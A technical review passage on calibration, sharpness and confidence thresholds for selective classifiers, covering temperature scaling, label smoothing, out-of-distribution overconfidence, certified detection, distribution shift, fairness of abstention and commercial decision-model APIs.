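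The same problem occurs with forecasts of continuous quantities, for which there are several definitions of calibration. *On a conjectured sharpness principle for probabilistic forecasting with calibration* (2009) proves a weak form of the principle. *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (2011) gives an example that shows why the definition matters. On two occasions, a quantity is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A forecaster puts half the probability below 1/3 on the first occasion and half below 2/3 on the second. Both forecasts are wrong, but the errors cancel, so the forecaster passes one of the weaker tests of calibration. Measured by entropy, these forecasts are even sharper than the correct ones. (Measured by variance, they are less sharp.)

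Sharpness also differs from coverage at a particular threshold. If the threshold is 0.8 instead of 0.9, the classifier that always reports 0.84 answers every image, while the road-sign classifier still answers only 60%. The less sharp classifier is then more decisive, but 16% of its answers are wrong, compared with 5% of the road-sign classifier's. The principle also can't help a designer who requires 95% coverage at a threshold of 0.9 from a three-class model that is 84% accurate, because no calibrated classifier with that accuracy can meet the requirement.

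### Nelson's decisiveness and robustness scores

Kenric Nelson proposed a different way to measure decisiveness, using the probability that a classifier gives to the true class. If these probabilities are $x_1, \dots, x_N$ for $N$ inputs, their generalised mean is

$$M_\rho = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N x_i^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Nelson uses three values of $\rho$. With $\rho = 1$, the formula gives the ordinary average, which Nelson calls decisiveness. As $\rho$ approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, or geometric accuracy, which carries the same information as the usual training penalty. With $\rho = -2/3$, it gives a score that Nelson calls robustness. This score depends mostly on cases where the true class got almost no probability, and it doesn't measure resistance to small changes in the input.

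Here are the scores for the three classifiers, again with the remaining probability split evenly between the other two classes:

| Classifier | Decisiveness | Geometric accuracy | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road-sign classifier | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Always 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Always 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.06 |

The overconfident classifier has the best decisiveness score and by far the worst robustness score. A designer who optimised for decisiveness alone would therefore get an overconfident classifier.

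In *Applying the Decisiveness and Robustness Metrics to Convolutional Neural Networks*, George, Barrera and Nelson (2020) state that a classifier's decisiveness would equal its accuracy if it reported its uncertainty perfectly. The classifier that always reports 0.84 is a counterexample, because it is calibrated and 84% accurate but has a decisiveness of 0.72.

George and colleagues tested two image networks, AlexNet and the newer DenseNet, on German road signs in 43 classes and on ImageNet. They calculated each score twice, once from the network's probabilities (the reported score) and once from how often predictions with similar probabilities were right (the measured score). On the road signs, AlexNet had an accuracy of 0.974, a reported decisiveness of 0.973 and a measured decisiveness of 0.962. The researchers concluded that the networks were slightly overconfident but that reported and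 measured scores were consistent. The scores were less consistent on ImageNet, where AlexNet's geometric accuracy was 0.063 as reported and 0.185 as measured.

The robustness score also depended heavily on an arbitrary setting. A single probability of zero makes the whole score zero, so George and colleagues raised all very small probabilities to a fixed minimum. For DenseNet on the road signs, robustness was 0.71 with a minimum of 0.05, 0.26 with a minimum of 0.001 and 0.02 with no minimum, while decisiveness stayed at 0.938. Robustness scores are comparable only if they are calculated with the same minimum.

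### Temperature scaling

The most popular way to recalibrate a trained network is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. Davis explains that an engineer picks the temperature that gives the best calibration on held-out data, and that scaling doesn't change which class is most probable.

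With two classes, confidence after scaling is $1/(1+e^{-g/T})$, where $g$ is the gap between the logits and $T$ is the temperature. Suppose a network is overconfident and the best temperature is 1.5. Reaching a confidence of 0.9 then takes a gap of 3.30 instead of 2.20, so a system with a fixed threshold of 0.9 will abstain more often. But scaling doesn't change the order of the inputs, because a larger gap means higher confidence at any temperature. An engineer could therefore get the same answers without scaling by raising the threshold to 27/28, or about 0.964, which is the original network's confidence at a gap of 3.30.

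The same holds for any adjustment that strictly increases with confidence, as *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes for language models. An adjustment that produces ties, however, can reduce coverage. For example, merging the road-sign classifier's two upper levels and reporting 0.883 for all 900 images keeps it perfectly calibrated. But no threshold can then separate the 600 images with a 5% error rate from the other 300, and coverage at 0.9 falls from 60% to zero. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, advise against calibrating by bins for this reason.

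With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change the order of the inputs. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with two inputs:

| Logits | Confidence at $T = 1$ | Confidence at $T = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

The first row has two rival classes moderately close to the winner, while the second has one very close and one far behind. Raising the temperature gives a lot of probability to both rivals in the first row but less to the distant rival in the second, so the two rows swap order at a temperature of about 1.7.

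Rabanser and Papernot argue that such reversals need finely tuned logits and affect very few inputs. Their example doesn't support this, since both logit patterns are ordinary and the reversal still occurs when they change slightly. Their experiments are better evidence that the effect is small. They trained three networks of different sizes on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and averaged the results over five runs. Temperature scaling consistently lowered the expected calibration error but left selective performance largely unchanged. They found the same for Gemma 3 4B, a small language model, on two multiple-choice tests. They also cite Galil and colleagues (2023), who found that temperature scaling can slightly improve the ranking.

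*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) tested models that use health records and chest X-rays to judge whether intensive-care patients have each of 25 conditions. Each condition is a separate yes-or-no question, so temperature scaling can't reorder the patients. It lowered the calibration error of one model, MedFuse, from 2.08 to 1.97 percentage points, but the main measure of performance with abstention stayed at 0.705.

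### Training methods that lower confidence

Other methods improve calibration during training, and these can change the ranking a great deal. In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) compared ordinary training with several of these methods, including mixup, focal loss and label smoothing. Mixup trains a network on blends of two images and their labels. Focal loss gives less weight to examples the network already gets right. Label smoothing lowers the true class's training target slightly below 1 and gives the difference to the other classes.

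The table shows their results for four types of network on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs. Each number is the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage, in thousandths, so 9.9 means an average error rate of about 1%.

| Network | Ordinary training | Mixup | Focal loss | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet110 | 9.9 | 15.1 | 10.7 | 24.5 |
| WideResNet | 4.9 | 6.2 | 6.9 | 16.7 |
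| DenseNet | 6.2 | 8.6 | 7.2 | 19.4 |
| ConvMixer | 8.3 | 9.9 | 9.6 | 18.5 |

Ordinary training was best every time, and label smoothing at least doubled the average risk. On CIFAR-100, label smoothing was again worse than ordinary training on all four networks, but mixup gave a lower average risk on three. Part of that gain came from higher accuracy. After Zhu and colleagues subtracted the risk that would remain with a perfect ranking, mixup was better than ordinary training on only one network, ConvMixer.

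*Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) reports similar harm on ImageNet. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that suitable calibration methods can help detect errors in certain tasks. The mixed results for mixup fit both views, but the evidence against label smoothing is much more consistent.

Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of label smoothing in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* by varying nothing else between training runs. For $K$ classes and a smoothing level $\alpha$, the target for the true class is $1 - \alpha + \alpha/K$, and the target for every other class is $\alpha/K$. With three road-sign classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the targets are 0.933, 0.033 and 0.033.

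They trained two kinds of network on ImageNet, and a third to label every pixel in street scenes. Smoothing sometimes made the networks more accurate when they answered everything, but it made selective risk worse at low coverage. With errors limited to 1%, coverage on ImageNet was close to zero for all the networks trained with smoothing. In one street scene, a smoothed network and an ordinary one both mistook part of a pavement for road, but the smoothed network was very confident and the ordinary one was much less sure.

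Xia and colleagues also mixed ordinary ImageNet photographs with sketches of the same classes and let each network answer the 10% of images it was most confident about. These are the errors among the 9,088 accepted images:

| Smoothing level | Errors on photographs | Errors on sketches | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 74 | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 174 | 296 | 5.2% |
| 0.2 | 225 | 549 | 8.5% |
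| 0.3 | 258 | 647 | 10.0% |

It isn't obvious why smoothing should do this. If a network learned the smoothed targets perfectly, it would report $(1-\alpha)q + \alpha/K$ for an answer with probability $q$ of being right. This increases with $q$, so the ranking would be the same as before. Real networks, however, fit some images better than others. Xia and colleagues calculated how smoothing changes the training signal for the highest logit. Compared with ordinary training, it adds a downward push of

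$$\alpha\left(q - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

Suppose a network with 1,000 classes assigns the same confidence to its answers on two images, but one answer has a 95% chance of being right and the other only 30%. With $\alpha = 0.1$, smoothing's downward push on confidence is 0.095 for the first answer and 0.030 for the second, so it is about three times as strong for the answer more likely to be right.

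The damage is partly reversible. Among answers with the same confidence, the smoothed networks' mistakes tend to have higher top logits. Xia and colleagues therefore subtracted the average logit from each logit, divided by a measure of the logits' overall size, and used the largest result as the score. This recovered most of the lost selective performance on smoothed networks and did little for ordinary ones. The new score isn't a probability, so users have to set the threshold from labelled data.

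### Losses that raise confidence

All three methods in the CIFAR-10 comparison counteract overconfidence, so their results don't show what happens when a designer trains for more confidence. A simple case can be worked out directly. Take a two-class network and add half the entropy of its output to the usual training penalty, which rewards it for being sure. If an answer has probability $q$ of being right, the network minimises its expected penalty by reporting a confidence $p$ that satisfies

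$$q = p - \tfrac12\, p(1-p) \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For an answer that is right 84% of the time, the best report is 0.93. A system that acts at 0.9 would accept answers with only an 80% chance of being right. The extra decisiveness therefore comes directly from miscalibration. But $p$ still increases with $q$, so the ranking of answers is unchanged, and raising the threshold to about 0.96 restores the 90% standard.

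This calculation assumes that the network fits every input perfectly. Label smoothing would also be harmless under that assumption, but it causes problems in practice, so a designer who adds such a reward should measure selective risk before and after.

### Better rankings

A classifier can become more decisive at the same error rate if its ranking improves. Rabanser and Papernot compare real classifiers with one that ranks every right answer ahead of every wrong one. With that ranking, the road-sign classifier's error rate at 60% coverage would be 0% instead of 5%. They attribute the shortfall to five causes: labels that the input doesn't fully determine, a model that is too simple, poor ranking, sampling noise, and practical problems such as incomplete training or changed data.

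In their CIFAR-100 experiments, averaging five separately trained networks improved selective performance the most, and it also improved calibration. Self-adaptive training, which relabels uncertain examples during training, slightly improved both. Zhu and colleagues report gains on both measures from searching for network weights where small changes barely affect the training loss. These results suggest that training doesn't always have to sacrifice one goal for the other.

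Rabanser and Papernot also tested whether a network's internal features contain information about its mistakes that its confidence doesn't reflect. They trained a small second network to predict the first one's mistakes from those features. On CIFAR-100, the second network predicted mistakes considerably better than an ordinary network's confidence did, with or without temperature scaling. It was almost no better than the confidence of the averaged networks, which already reflected most of that information.

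Multicalibration is a stronger form of calibration that requires confidence to match accuracy within many subgroups as well as overall. Suppose the 600 road-sign images at 0.95 include 300 taken in daylight, of which 297 are right, and 300 taken at night, of which 273 are right. Ordinary calibration allows the classifier to report 0.95 for all of them, but multicalibration across day and night requires 0.99 for the daylight images and 0.91 for the night ones. Meeting this requirement makes the classifier sharper, and the owner can have it answer only the daylight images, with a 1% error rate.

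Calibration within subgroups is easy to measure badly. Lechuga López and colleagues attribute their medical models' poor results to severe miscalibration for patients who have a condition. For one respiratory condition, MedFuse had an overall calibration error of 0.7 points, but 92 points among patients with the condition and 6 among those without it. The measure appears to group patients by their true label, which makes even a calibrated model look miscalibrated. If 6% of patients have a condition and a model predicts "no" with confidence 0.94 for everyone, it is perfectly calibrated, yet all its predictions for patients with the condition are wrong. The large errors may therefore reflect low resolution on rare conditions, which recalibration can't fix.

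One of their results fits this explanation. When rare positive cases were given more weight during training, MedFuse's average score with abstention rose from 0.705 to 0.764, and its overall calibration error rose from 2.1 to 4.9 points. The improvement varied widely between conditions, and the researchers say such gains were small and rarely significant across their models.

Higher accuracy can also be mistaken for better abstention. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) finds that language models trained to abstain do better mostly because their answers are more accurate, not because they choose better when to abstain. Higher accuracy is still a real gain, since it lets a model answer more often while staying calibrated. If the three-class road-sign model were right 88% of the time instead of 84%, the highest coverage compatible with calibration at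 a threshold of 0.9 would rise from 89% to 96%.

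## Does the threshold still work on unfamiliar, shifted or manipulated inputs?

The error rates and guarantees described so far hold only if new inputs come from the same source as the test data. When they don't, a classifier can assign 0.99 confidence to an image that belongs to none of its classes, or still assign 0.9 to answers that are now right only half the time.

### Confidence far from the training data

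In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that an ordinary ReLU network becomes almost certain of some label if its input moves far enough in almost any direction. The proof relies on the fact that a ReLU network consists of finitely many linear pieces. Take any input and keep multiplying it by larger numbers. It crosses from one piece to the next, but each piece is convex, so a straight line that leaves a piece never comes back to it. The input therefore ends up in a last piece and stays there. On that piece every logit changes at a constant rate, and the one with the highest rate pulls ahead of the others without limit. (The exception is a tie for the highest rate, which is very unlikely in a normally trained network.)

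Suppose the logits on the last linear piece are $x$ for "yes" and $-x$ for "no", so the gap is $2x$. If the training examples lie around $x = 1$, confidence there is 0.88. At $x = 10$, where there were no examples, it is within a few billionths of 1. Temperature scaling only moves this extreme confidence farther from the training examples. With a temperature of 3, confidence is 0.9987 at $x = 10$ but above 0.99999 at $x = 20$. A confidence threshold doesn't reject these outputs, because their confidence is high enough to pass.

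The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, since pixel values have a limited range, but in practice the range is wide enough for the same thing to happen. Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise images until the confidence of a network trained on CIFAR-10 reached 99.9%. The median scaling factor needed was 8.1. After they clipped the pixels back to the valid range, confidence was still above 95% on 99.9% of the images.

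They also measured average confidence on out-of-distribution images, here called foreign images, which belong to none of the network's classes. The last column is for a network also trained to be unsure about noise, including noise altered to raise the network's confidence.

| Images | Ordinary network | Trained to be unsure about noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| House numbers | 0.80 | 0.26 |
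| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Noise | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.00 | 0.11 |

The extra training did not reduce accuracy, and it worked well on noise and house numbers. It did not help with CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like those in CIFAR-10.

*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) gives one reason why similar-looking foreign images are hard to catch. A network's final layer responds strongly to some combinations of features and barely responds to others. If a foreign image differs from the training images only in ways the final layer barely responds to, its logits, and therefore its confidence, are nearly the same as theirs. For example, a sign reader whose final layer uses only colour and outline would give a red octagonal tray the same confidence as a stop sign.

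### Making confidence fall with distance

An ordinary network has one fixed value for each weight. In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) instead give the weights a normal distribution around their trained values and average the predictions. With two classes, confidence is then approximately

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-r}}, \qquad r = \frac{|m|}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}$$

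where $m$ is the average logit gap and $v$ its variance. Far from the data, $m$ grows in proportion to distance, but so does the standard deviation $\sqrt{v}$. The ratio $r$ levels off, and confidence stays below 1.

Confidence that stays below 1 may still exceed the threshold. In the example above, the gap is $2x$. If the weight 2 has a standard deviation of 1, confidence is 0.84 at $x = 1$ and approaches 0.96 as $x$ grows, so a system with a threshold of 0.9 would abstain on the training examples and act on the foreign inputs. A standard deviation of 2 lowers the limit to 0.83, but it also lowers confidence at $x = 1$ to 0.78.

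*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) removes this limit by adding a source of variance that is negligible near the data and grows with the cube of the distance from it. The standard deviation then grows faster than the average gap, so $r$ falls to zero and confidence falls to $1/K$ for any number of classes $K$. This solves the problem at extreme distances, but CIFAR-100 photographs are not extremely far from CIFAR-10.

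### Proving that a network must be unsure

Low confidence can also be a requirement to prove. For a set $Z$ of foreign inputs, a distance $\epsilon$ and a cap $\kappa$, the requirement is

$$\forall z \in Z,\ \forall x:\ \|x - z\|_\infty \le \epsilon \ \Rightarrow\ \mathrm{conf}(f(x)) \le \kappa$$

where $\|x - z\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) introduced a training method for this, called GOOD, in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*. It calculates the lowest and highest value that each unit can take, layer by layer. If a unit computes $2a - b$, with $a$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.3, its value lies between 0.5 and 1.1. At the last layer, these ranges limit how far any logit can lead any other. With ten classes and a maximum lead of 1, confidence is at most 0.23, as in the earlier table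 of logit gaps. Training lowers these limits on a large collection of foreign photographs while the network learns its normal task.

One of their examples is a photograph of a chimpanzee, which is not a CIFAR-10 class. They proved that their network's confidence stays below 22.7% for any change to the pixels of up to 0.01 of the pixel range. A competing network, trained to give low confidence on unfamiliar images but without such bounds, had low confidence on the original photograph but became overconfident after a change of that size.

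These papers summarise their results with the AUC, the probability that a random familiar image gets higher confidence than a random foreign one. Random scores would give 50%. The guaranteed AUC assumes that every foreign image gets the highest confidence its proof allows, so it is zero for networks without a proof.

On CIFAR-10, GOOD appeared to cost no accuracy, since both it and an ordinary network of the same design reached 90.1%. But that design was itself weak. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) compared a retrained GOOD network with a better ordinary one, and the gap was more than seven points. Their own method, ProoD, nearly eliminates it:

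| Method | Task | Accuracy | Ordinary network | Foreign images | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD | House numbers | 96.3% | 95.5% | CIFAR-100 | 97.3% |
| GOOD, retrained | CIFAR-10 | 87.4% | 95.0% | House numbers | 43.4% |
| ProoD | CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | 95.0% | House numbers | 53.3% |
| ProoD | CIFAR-100 | 77.2% | 77.4% | House numbers | 19.7% |
| ProoD | Nine types of animal | 97.3% | 96.3% | Aircraft | 67.4% |

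The allowed change is 0.03 per pixel in the first row and 0.01 in the others.

ProoD keeps its accuracy by leaving the classifier alone and training a small second network, the discriminator, to estimate the probability $q(x)$ that an input is familiar. The final probability of class $y$ is

$$p_y(x) = q(x)\, p^{\text{classifier}}_y(x) + \frac{1 - q(x)}{K}$$

No class's confidence can exceed $q(x) + (1 - q(x))/K$, so proving a bound on the discriminator's output $q$ is enough to cap confidence. With ten classes, a cap of 0.5 requires $q$ to be at most 0.44 throughout the neighbourhood, while reaching 0.9 on a familiar image requires $q$ to be at least 0.89. If the discriminator can't separate the two groups that widely, the classifier must either be less confident on familiar images or exceed the cap on unfamiliar ones. A constraint on the discriminator's last layer also makes $q$ fall to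 zero far from the data, which fixes the problem Hein and colleagues found.

A guaranteed AUC measures ranking, but a working system needs a threshold. Meinke and colleagues concede that no method at the time, including theirs, could give a useful guarantee at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. In *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023) tried to improve on this by putting a denoising model in front of ProoD's classifier. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the combined system accepted 5% of unaltered foreign images at such a threshold. Attacks that changed each pixel by up to 0.01 raised this to 35%, and the method couldn't guarantee a rate below 100%. For changes limited in total size, they report a guaranteed rate of 68%, but the true worst case could be higher because foreign images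 that the method fails to certify get a score of zero and count as rejected.

### Thresholds set on old data

Familiar classes can change too. In the earlier example, two equally common classes overlap, with low-risk cases spread around 0 and high-risk cases around 2. The classifier abstains when its confidence is below 0.86, which gives a selective risk of 5%. The table shows what happens if the inputs change and the rule stays the same.

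| Change | Coverage | Selective risk | Wrong among "high risk" answers | Wrong among "low risk" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Only 10% of cases are high-risk | 57% | 5% | 32% | 0.6% |
| High-risk cases move from 2 to 1 | 46% | 23% | 13% | 25% |
| An attacker moves every case 0.5 towards the other class | 42% | 19% | 19% | 19% |

In the second row, the classes look the same as before and only their frequencies change. Selective risk stays at 5% because the two classes are mirror images, but almost a third of "high risk" answers are now wrong. Anyone who knows the new frequencies can easily correct for this change. Meinke and colleagues show, for familiar and foreign inputs, that changing only the frequencies shifts the logit gap by a constant. Here the constant is $\ln(0.1/0.9)$, or −2.20, which lowers a reported 0.86 for "high risk" to 0.41.

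With this correction and the same threshold, the classifier answers 83% of cases and gets 2.7% of those wrong. But it labels 21% of high-risk cases "low risk", up from 2.8%. A hospital that mainly wants to avoid missing high-risk patients would be worse off and need a separate error limit for each class.

In the third row, the frequencies are unchanged but high-risk cases look more like low-risk ones. When the classifier answers a high-risk case, it is now right only half the time, and no constant correction fixes this. With new labelled data, an engineer could move the boundary and choose a new threshold that meets the 5% error limit, but coverage would be only 1.7% because recalibration can't restore the information that used to separate the classes.

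### Manipulated inputs

Under the attack in the last row of the table, abstention still reduces the share of altered cases that get a wrong label from 31% to 8%. But the 5% limit on selective risk no longer holds.

Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) prove in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* that enlarging the abstention region always lowers the error on attacked inputs and raises the error on normal ones. The error on normal inputs rises because they count every abstention on a normal input as an error. In their example, it rises from 16% to 46%, although the share of wrong answers falls from 16% to 3%.

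An attacker can also manipulate confidence directly. In experiments in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), confidence was worse than chance at telling attacked images from clean ones, because the attack raised it. A different score, based on whether the decision stays the same after slight changes to the image, had an AUC of 73% at a change of 8/255 per pixel. When the attack also optimised for stability, the AUC fell to 5%. But the attack then succeeded much less often, so under this objective an attacker could rarely fool the model and escape detection at the same time. The researchers didn't test stronger attacks of this type.

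*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) proposes a certified detector, one backed by a proof, that rejects suspicious inputs without changing the classifier. The paper notes that such detectors have received far less attention than those tested only by experiment.

### Less evidence in the input

An input can also become less informative, as when a video feed drops frames. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) tested this with 300 multiple-choice questions and Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model. Each response included a confidence score. With up to 18 frames per video and a threshold of 0.71, the model answered 63.7% of the questions, and 9.4% of those answers were wrong. With six frames, it answered 53.7%, and 9.3% of those answers were wrong.

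When two thirds of the frames were removed, the model's average confidence fell only from 0.83 to 0.80. That small drop was about right, because the error rate without abstention rose only from 23.6% to 27.4%. Ortiz concludes from the drop that the model is overconfident, but calibration requires confidence to follow accuracy, not the number of frames. The threshold worked as intended, withholding more answers and keeping the error rate among the rest steady, although that rate is uncertain by a couple of percentage points because the six-frame test had 161 answers.

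Better evidence of overconfidence comes from a second experiment, which took confidence from the probabilities the model gave to the five answer letters:

| Frames shown | Accuracy | Average confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 18, whole video | 82.4% | 87.1% | 4.7 points |
| 6, whole video | 81.3% | 87.6% | 6.3 points |
| 6, first half only | 77.3% | 86.1% | 8.8 points |
| 6, second half only | 78.7% | 87.2% | 8.5 points |

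When half the video was missing, accuracy fell by four to five points, but confidence fell by at most one. Ortiz also cites a large 2019 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues, in which recalibration after training was not enough on shifted data, while ensembles of several networks stayed calibrated.

### Detecting and repairing a shift

Labels for new inputs usually arrive late or cost money, so operators often monitor the model's outputs instead, but a shift can show up in one output and not another. When high-risk cases become rarer in the two-class example, the distribution of confidence and the coverage stay the same, while the share of "high risk" answers falls from 50% to 14%. When high-risk cases change in appearance instead, coverage drops by about ten percentage points.

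In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) built a more specific monitor for classifiers that block unsafe exchanges with language models. They trained small models on the classifier's internal state to estimate the chance that each "safe" or "unsafe" verdict is wrong. The monitor needs no new labels and raises an alarm when the share of verdicts rated likely wrong stays above its level in normal traffic. A simple count of blocked exchanges would miss harmful content that the classifier lets through, because that content doesn't change the count.

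Sandoval and Topcu tested the monitor by adding ten categories of harm, one at a time, that the small models had not been trained on. The monitor detected all ten in each of ten repetitions, typically when the new category had reached 11.5% of traffic. Repair, however, required labels. With a limited labelling budget, retraining only the small models restored the earlier performance, within a set tolerance, in 79 of 100 cases. A looser budget raised this to 87, and the rest would have required retraining the classifier itself. The shifts were simulated, and a language model supplied the reference labels. They also warn that the monitor can miss a shift that leaves its estimates unchanged.

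### Different error rates for different groups

A shift can also exist within the population from the start, if the classes look different in different groups. Suppose high-risk patients in one small group have weaker symptoms, so their measurements center on 0.5 instead of 2. These patients make up 5% of all cases, and other high-risk patients make up 45%. The classifier uses the same rule as before.

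| | Error without abstention | Error among answers at 0.86 |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 18.5% | 7.9% |
| Most high-risk patients | 16% | 5% |
| High-risk patients with weak symptoms | 69% | 81% |

Abstention cuts the average error by more than half, but it raises the small group's error rate and widens the gap between the two groups of high-risk patients from 53 to 76 points. Most of the small group are on the wrong side of the boundary, and the few correct answers for this group are mostly near the boundary, where abstention removes them.

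These numbers are invented, so they show that the pattern can occur but not how common it is. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Jones and colleagues (2021) on the risks of abstention for underrepresented groups. An operator can check for the problem by measuring selective risk and coverage separately for each group, which requires enough labelled cases from the smallest group. Raising the threshold is not a safe substitute, because in the example it would increase the small group's error rate further.

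### Low confidence on purpose

Rabanser and colleagues describe a way to misuse abstention. A lender that wants to avoid certain applicants could train its model to have low confidence for them. The system would then label these applicants "uncertain" and send them to a slow or demanding review, which many would abandon. Regulators would see few outright rejections, and an audit of accuracy would find nothing wrong because the model's most probable label for these applicants would still be right. Rabanser and colleagues built such a model and found that it could lower confidence for chosen inputs while staying accurate.

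The proposed audit checks calibration instead. If the model is right for 95% of the chosen applicants but reports a confidence of 0.6, a reliability diagram shows the gap between accuracy and confidence. The auditor runs the model on a reference dataset with known outcomes and checks whether the calibration error stays below an agreed tolerance. The lender may want to keep its model secret, so the audit uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that shows the confidences came from the lender's model without revealing anything about its weights.

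The reference data must include enough of the affected people. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 applicants, and the lender has lowered the model's confidence to 0.6 for 200 of them, whose labels are right 95% of the time. Another 800 applicants have a genuine confidence of 0.6, and their labels are right 60% of the time. The combined accuracy for these 1,000 applicants is 67%, 7 points above their stated confidence. If the model is otherwise calibrated, the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.007, which would pass almost any tolerance. Checking the 200 applicants separately would reveal a gap of 35 points, but the auditor would have to know which group to check.

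A strict tolerance would catch more cases, but it would also fail models that are underconfident by accident. ConvNeXt, the image classifier mentioned earlier, had an ECE of 0.094 without anyone trying to exclude people. The audit measures miscalibration and can't establish intent. It also can't detect a lender that collects too little data about a group, so that its model has both low accuracy and low confidence on them. That model could be perfectly calibrated and still abstain on the same people, sending them into the same review.

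## What happens when thresholds are used in deployed systems?

Since September 2026, several companies have sold "decision models", which choose from a fixed set of answers and attach a probability to each choice. They are cheap and fast enough to run on every support message or police report, and customers' software can act directly on the probability. Customers still have to pick a threshold, often without knowing how accurate the probabilities are on their own data.

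### What the makers say about the probabilities

The first of these models was Jev, made by TypeSafe. A customer sends it a text and a list of questions, and Jev returns an answer and a probability for each question, without any prose. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, Almeida (2026) says every answer comes with calibrated probabilities, which he explains as "higher confidence means higher accuracy". This describes good ranking rather than calibration, and even a badly overconfident model can rank its answers well.

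Islam (2026) points out in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* that the launch post also uses the predictions of larger models as reference probabilities. A model can match a larger model's probabilities and still be miscalibrated. For example, if both assign 0.9 to answers that are right 80% of the time, both are overconfident.

OpenAI sells a similar service. Its developer guide, *Decisions*, says the service can check conditions, select from fixed options and score text or images against a rubric. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) emphasises speed, reporting answers up to ten times faster than the same underlying model, GPT-6 Luna, gives through OpenAI's general interface. Willison (2026), in *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, gives an example in which the model was asked whether a photograph of two pelicans contained any mammals and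 returned a probability of 0.0. This may be a small probability after rounding, but taken literally it means that a mammal is impossible.

### Moving the threshold away from 0.5

These services turn a probability into a yes or no at a default threshold of 0.50. In October 2026, Husain and Saha tested whether customers should keep that default in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*. They used 100 logs of conversations and actions from an AI agent that handles apartment rentals. People had already marked each log as a pass or a failure, such as a botched booking or a missed handover to a human. Six models from five companies, including Jev and OpenAI's, estimated the probability that each log contained a failure.

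Husain and Saha judged the models by precision, the share of flagged logs that really contain a failure, and recall, the share of failures that the model flags. They combined the two into the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{failures flagged}}{\text{logs flagged} + \text{all failures}}$$

OpenAI's model separated failures from passes best. Only OpenAI's model, Perplexity's Decider and Liquid's d1-ultra could reach at least 80% on both precision and recall at some threshold. Tuning the threshold for F1 helped these three less than it helped two weaker models, Liquid's d1 and Cloudflare's Clef Flash. A bad default threshold can therefore make a model look worse than it is, but the two models that gained most from tuning still could not reach 80% on both measures.

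A best threshold below 0.50 doesn't prove that a model is miscalibrated. Flagging one more log that has probability $p$ of containing a failure adds, on average, $2p$ to the numerator of the F1 formula and 1 to the denominator, so F1 rises only if $p$ is greater than half the current F1. A perfectly calibrated model whose best F1 is 0.8 should use a threshold of about 0.4.

Tuning the threshold also doesn't turn scores into probabilities. Husain and Saha give the example of a model that scores every failure 0.40 and every pass 0.10. With a threshold of 0.50, the model misses every failure. Lowering the threshold to 0.30 eliminates the errors, but a score of 0.40 still corresponds to a 100% chance of failure. They treat calibration as a separate step that makes the scores more useful as estimates of confidence.

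The results are also imprecise with 100 logs. If 40 of them contained failures, a model that caught 32 would have a recall of 80%, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points. Husain and Saha recommend choosing the threshold on some of the logs and measuring performance on the rest, but that leaves even fewer logs for the measurement.

### Is Jev calibrated?

*Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026), by the transport researchers Rafe and Das, is the most thorough independent test. They used Jev to extract facts, such as whether a driver fell asleep or hit an animal, from Texas police officers' descriptions of crashes. Jev answered 27 questions about each of 195,857 descriptions, at a total cost of $30.22. The researchers then compared its probabilities with 2,416 human judgments of what the descriptions said.

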